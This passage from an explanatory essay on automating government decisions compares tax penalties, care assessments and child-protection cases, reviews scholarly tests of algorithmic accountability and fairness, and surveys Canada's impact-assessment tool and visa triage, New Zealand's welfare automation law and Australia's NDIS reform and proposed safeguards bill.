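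| How fast somebody can undo it | Before, one appeal at a time; after, for everyone at once | Before, at the next visit; after, slowly for one person, but for everyone once the formula changes | Never completely, before or after |

Automation increases accountability in the first case. Suppose the penalty is £100 for any return that arrives after 31 January, unless the taxpayer has a reasonable excuse. The clerks used to miss some late returns and let off some callers who sounded upset, and they recorded neither. The software compares each return's arrival date with the deadline and sends late filers a letter that states both dates and explains how to claim an excuse. Only an appeals officer can now make exceptions, and she must record her reasons, so nobody can quietly spare a friend.

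Errors also become easier to find and reverse. If the filing website failed on the last evening and 4,000 people filed the next morning, the tax office could see the cluster in its records and refund all £400,000 with one instruction. Under the clerks, each of those people would have had to appeal, and many would not have bothered over £100. All this depends on keeping the appeals officer. If the tax office dismissed her to save money, people with good excuses would be worse off than they were under the soft-hearted clerks.

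There are reasons both for and against automating the care assessment. One nurse might give a woman 40 hours a week and another 30, whereas the formula always gives the same hours for the same answers. But if her ventilator alarm goes off most nights and the form has no question about nights, only a nurse could add hours for that. An auditor can see that everyone with a ventilator lost hours in the same month, which no single nurse would know. The city could keep both kinds of knowledge by letting the nurse change the formula's figure with written reasons, and by having the auditor read those reasons to find out what the form leaves out. Australia's aged-care tool did not let assessors change its result.

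The parent in the third case loses the most. She could still appeal, but she could not question whoever had believed the neighbour's statement over hers. Mistakes would also be very hard to find, because once a court has removed a child, nobody learns whether the child would have been safe at home, just as nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come to court. A wrongful removal also cannot be undone in the way a tax penalty can be refunded with interest, because no court can give a two-year-old back the year she spent away from her parents.

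Agencies can still automate parts of child protection. Software can find every mention of an injury in a 900-page file, or help staff choose which hotline calls to investigate, as in Allegheny County. The parent can still try to persuade a judge, although a search that missed a report favourable to the parent would mislead both of them.

### Coglianese and Lai's test

A system can be fully accountable and still do its job badly. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) gives public managers a test of whether machine learning is likely to work, beginning with four preconditions.

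To automate a decision, an agency needs enough money, computing power and skilled staff to build, test and oversee the system. It also needs a goal precise enough to state mathematically. If the goal is fairness, someone must first define it and decide how much accuracy to give up for it. The agency needs plenty of data about repeated events, which investigators have for matching DNA samples but not for deciding whether a particular defendant drove through a particular junction on a particular day. The data must also resemble the cases the system will handle. A model trained in a stable economy may forecast unemployment badly in a pandemic, although human economists may too. An agency need not meet any of these conditions perfectly, but it should drop a project that falls well short on one.

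If the project passes, the agency compares it with the existing process on how well it does the task, how it treats the people directly affected, and how it affects everyone else. A chatbot that gives mediocre answers may still be better than hours on hold, and eBay's fully automated system for settling disputes leaves customers more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. How much accuracy an agency may trade for savings depends on the stakes. A postal service can accept a few more misdirected letters if sorting becomes much cheaper, but an inspector of offshore oil rigs should not miss more hazards to save money. Where the stakes are high and the software largely replaces human decisions, Coglianese and Lai advise agencies to test it carefully and, in many cases, to consult the public while designing it.

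Language models have loosened the preconditions on goals and data, since they can apply the hardship clause without a mathematical goal or past claims. The city still needs a set of claims with agreed answers, but now mainly to test whether the model does better than its officials.

Coglianese and Lai also argue that American due process does not require a human decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, six years after *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the burden on the government. A program that makes fewer errors at lower cost does well on that test, and Coglianese and Lai suggest that due process might one day require such a program. Their argument is stronger for the late-filing penalty, where anyone can count the errors, than for the care assessment, which has no agreed measure of error.

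### Judging the office as well as the software

The comparison can also leave out most of what happens to an applicant. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness is a property of the whole organisation that makes a decision, along with its staff, its appeals and the society around it, so asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is a category error.

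The long argument over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was about its higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants. Narayanan asks whether using it would have been just if the rates had been equal. The state would still be jailing people for crimes they might commit, and an audit of error rates can't settle whether it should. Suppliers of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether its product predicts good work. One program gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview.

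Narayanan also questions the precondition that an agency know its goals precisely. In a 1959 paper, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract and that they discover them only by choosing between actual policies. The city's councillors may not know how much they would spend to prevent one disconnection until they see which households each threshold leaves out. Narayanan suggests that officials may have to settle their goals while the model is being built and tested. For the city, this would mean running each draft on past applications and showing the councillors the results before they vote.

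A city that looks at the whole office, and not only at whether software or officials decide better, might choose to spend the money on the allowance itself. Suppose it has £500,000, enough for 2,500 payments of £200, and a better scoring model would cost £100,000. Suppose also that, without the model, 30% of recipients are households that would have lost their electricity if they had not been paid. The scheme then reaches 750 of the households it is meant for. With the model, the city can pay only 2,000 households, so it reaches more of the intended households only if they make up more than 37.5% of recipients. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under some conditions, wider access does more good than better prediction.

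The whole-office view also explains why appeals so often disappear, since they need staff and the agency hoped to cut staff costs. Narayanan describes suppliers who promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to small print requiring a person to make the final decision. The city can avoid this by including the cost of appeals in its estimates from the start. If software saves £15 on each of 10,000 cases, it saves £150,000 before appeals, but 800 appeals at £120 each would reduce that by £96,000, to £54,000. If £54,000 doesn't justify the project, the city should not go ahead and make up the savings by making appeals harder.

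This approach is weak because it has no obvious stopping point. Every benefits system reflects how a society treats poverty, and a benefits office cannot correct that treatment before replacing its software. Narayanan also concedes that researchers can hardly test the common claim that small technical fixes delay deeper reform.

### Limits that accuracy cannot lift

All these tests would allow a machine to make any decision, provided that the machine and the office using it were good enough. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson disagree in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), where they seek a defence of human judgment that would hold even if machines outperformed every expert. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day stand trial before other jurors, and this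 makes the verdict an act of self-government. Because a machine has no prospect of standing trial, they conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

This argument is persuasive for juries, whose members come from the public and go back to it. It is much weaker for other decision-makers. A Canadian official will never need a Canadian visitor visa, and few judges in child protection cases are at real risk of losing their own children. The argument also doesn't count against the automated tax penalty, because the legislators who set it file tax returns too. Since the rule leaves nothing to judgment, it is enough that its makers are subject to it.

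Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that governments may not delegate to software any decision that involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person must take part in making such a decision, not just supervise the system or review its output afterwards, because somebody must be accountable for the result and software cannot be. Better software makes the problem worse, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for an official to justify disagreeing with it.

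Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people wrote the software's rules. They reply that rules written in advance do not settle these decisions. The second is that another AI system could check the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain of authority, which still does not end in a person. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that software can be more consistent than an office and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but say that these advantages improve what the system does without settling who answers for it.

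The first reply works for standards but not for fixed rules. Under Engin and colleagues' four criteria, meeting any one is enough to require a human decision, which covers too many decisions. A £100 penalty is an exercise of coercive power, so read literally, the criteria would require a person to decide every such penalty. Engin and colleagues leave each field to work out where the boundary lies.

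Their answer to the third objection is also too hasty. As with Matthias's learning machines, the person who chose the software can answer for it, even if they never decide a case. The parent loses something narrower, because nobody has weighed her evidence and can tell her why they disbelieved her. That loss arises only when a decision depends on judgment about an individual, and it is most serious when nobody can reverse the result. Removing a child meets both conditions, and the tax penalty meets neither. A care assessment always meets the first and sometimes the second, since a person who goes without help for a week can suffer permanent harm.

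A law that reserves such decisions for people also has to define what counts as taking part in them. Unlike a judge who hears both parents, an official who signs 100 removals a day does not take part in the decisions. The law would have to guarantee a hearing, access to the whole file and enough time to read it.

For decisions that matter mainly in bulk, Engin and colleagues instead propose an institution that watches the overall pattern and has the power to correct it. Deleting one social network post seldom does much harm, but millions of deletions can narrow what the public can discuss. Watching the pattern is more practical than having a person oversee every deletion.

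### A right to a human decision

Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that the law should recognise a general right to have a human decide. He finds that none of four possible grounds justifies one: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and harm to others. In his view, the proper limits on machine decisions come from what predictive tools are technically unable to do. Within those limits, he would give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. In the usual statistical sense, a risk score is well calibrated if outcomes occur about as often as predicted, so that about 30 of every 100 people given a 30% risk have the predicted outcome.

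The bail study by Angelova and colleagues supports Huq's argument, because it shows that a right to a human decision can leave people with a worse decision. But a court can enforce calibration only where somebody can observe the outcome, so it can't do so for judgments about hardship or how a child would have fared at home. A score can also be well calibrated but predict the wrong thing, such as healthcare costs instead of illness. Huq's argument is therefore strong against a general right to a human decision, but it leaves room for specific rights, such as a parent's right to have a judge decide whether she loses her child.

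People sometimes prefer to have an algorithm decide. For *Worse Than Human?* (2021), Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch gave survey respondents imaginary decisions and asked whether they would prefer a person or an algorithm to make them. Many chose the algorithm, and respondents were more likely to choose it when told that it was cheaper, faster or more accurate. This undermines the claim that automated decisions are an affront to everyone who receives one. The survey does not show what applicants would choose in practice, because agencies seldom know how accurate their software is, let alone tell applicants. A majority's preference also cannot settle what the state owes to a parent who wants a hearing.

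### Canada's impact scores and visa triage

The Government of Canada requires federal departments to grade each algorithmic decision system with a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, before using the system. The tool weights every answer by how much risk it adds or removes. Answers about risks make up a raw impact score, and answers about safeguards make up a mitigation score. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes only 15% off its raw score, and otherwise it takes off nothing. The final score places the system in one of four levels, each with its own compulsory precautions.

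One system that helps manage work on employment insurance claims had a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. Its final score stayed at 30, which put it in the lowest level. At that level, the department does not have to get an outside review or give notice of the system.

The immigration department's software for sorting visitor visa applications is one level higher. It automatically approves eligibility in routine cases but cannot refuse anybody. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of applicants whom Canada has already approved for a visit in the past ten years. After the software approves eligibility, an officer checks whether anything else bars the applicant from entering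 and makes the final decision.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's assessment of this system with what applicants wrote about visas online. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, but only nine of the risk questions ask for a written explanation. It rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none, partly because the software only approves applications. Officers do not see the software's rules or its analysis, which should stop a label such as "complex" from prejudicing them. But an officer who has to assess eligibility can presumably infer that the software did not approve the application.

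The department also gave up a possible gain in accuracy to keep the system understandable. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the software and recommended experiments with more complex models, but the department kept its decision trees because people can follow how a tree reaches a result. The review dates from 2018, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, so it predates the 2019 directive on automated decisions and does not cover everything the directive requires.

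Applicants saw little of this. One described a friend who declared 1,500 Canadian dollars when he applied for a transit visa for a four-hour stop on the way to Japan. He was refused on the grounds that his finances were insufficient. Others compared waiting times to guess when they would get a decision, as the official estimate rose from about 210 days to more than 390. Posts about visitor visas made up only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 that Das and colleagues collected, and people with problems are more likely to post, so these posts show what can go wrong but not how often.

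By the five questions, an applicant whom the software approves loses nothing important. An applicant who is refused still has his case decided by an officer, but he may learn little from the letter and may lose a job or miss a family visit because of the delay. The questionnaire scores the software, so it can overlook a bad refusal letter from an officer. Letting software approve applications but not refuse them is still sensible, because the state then bears most of the harm from its mistakes and an officer has a chance to catch them.

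### New Zealand's welfare law

New Zealand limits automated welfare decisions to those that need no discretion, but it sets this limit mainly in official statements. The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill passed under urgency on 29 May 2026, and New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) records that it became law on 4 June. In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister, Louise Upston, promised to automate only straightforward decisions that "do not require discretion". 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reported that the ministry also ruled out generative AI.

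Earlier law let the Ministry of Social Development automate decisions only on listed subjects. According to its explanatory note, New Zealand Legislation's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* removes the list, so the ministry can approve software "to make any decision, exercise any power" under the provisions covered. The ministry must follow a standard covering accuracy, bias, transparency, human oversight and three other topics, but it approves that standard itself after consulting the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission. A later minister could therefore automate discretionary decisions without going back to Parliament, if the standard allowed it.

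The law also made some decisions straightforward, much as the Dutch had done with speeding fines. When a child in a caregiver's household turned 18, the ministry used to have discretion to keep paying for a child who was still at school. Now it must stop unless the caregiver confirms that the child is in education and not financially independent. *Modernising our processes* (2026), from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, says that if the caregiver does not reply, payments for the child will stop automatically.

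On 1 July the ministry announced one of the first uses. According to the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), software now reviews two benefits for people who are raising other people's children. It can continue a payment when the caregiver confirms online that nothing has changed, or suspend it when she misses the deadline. The suspension needs no more discretion than the late-filing penalty, because the software only has to compare dates. But a wrong penalty costs £100, while a wrong suspension can leave a household without money for food. Knowing whether a decision requires discretion helps us judge how hard it is to make, but not how much harm a mistake does. Work and Income promises to tell clients when software made a decision and to have a person carry out any review. But the review comes after the money has stopped, which *Goldberg v. Kelly* forbade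 in the United States.

### Australia's disability law and the safeguards bill

Australia's new disability law goes further, because it lets software make judgments. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for the support of about 774,000 people. Its latest reform bill became an Act on 20 August 2026, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament* (2026). The bill's explanatory memorandum, which iTnews quoted in July, defined the "evaluative determinations" that computers may make as including exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. The department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives the more modest examples of processing claims and payments, which seldom require forming a state of mind.

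The difference matters because the reform is meant to save money. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026) puts the planned reduction in spending growth at A$37.8 billion over four years. If an agency under that pressure had software judge what support a person needs, it could find it hard to resist setting the software to be strict. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that automated NDIS decisions would also be harder to review.

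Parliament added one safeguard for automation, requiring the agency's chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements on its website at least seven days before they start. That lets lawyers and disability groups learn that a system exists, but gives them very little time to influence it. Australian agencies also have a poor record of disclosure. The information commissioner's office looked at the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so.

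Some of the other amendments protect people better, although they do not mention software. Before suspending the plan of someone it cannot reach, the agency must try to contact them at least five times by their preferred means, with three to four months between the first and last attempts. Attempts made while the person is in hospital or homeless do not count. New Zealand's caregivers would benefit from a similar rule. The amendments on debt would have made Robodebt much harder to run. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must tell people why it thinks they owe a debt, give them 28 days to respond and then explain any decision to recover it.

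The same amendments also provide for an automatic refusal that does not involve a computer. If the agency does not decide within 90 days whether to reassess someone's plan, the law treats the request as refused. The applicant can then ask for a review instead of waiting indefinitely, but nobody has considered her case or given her a reason.

A separate proposal, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, would set common rules for all federal agencies. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced it on 7 September 2026, and its second reading opened the same day. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a record kept by an independent website, lists the bill as still before parliament, with no later stage. With some exceptions, the bill would forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgments. It would also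 require a risk assessment before automation, a meaningful explanation for the people affected, a human override for high-risk systems and a public register. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would audit the systems.

These provisions cover most of the five questions, and the ban on automating discretion would put into law what New Zealand's minister promised. How far the ban would restrain the NDIS depends on its exceptions. The bill may not pass, as Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reports that the government is unlikely to support it while the Attorney-General's Department works on its own framework.
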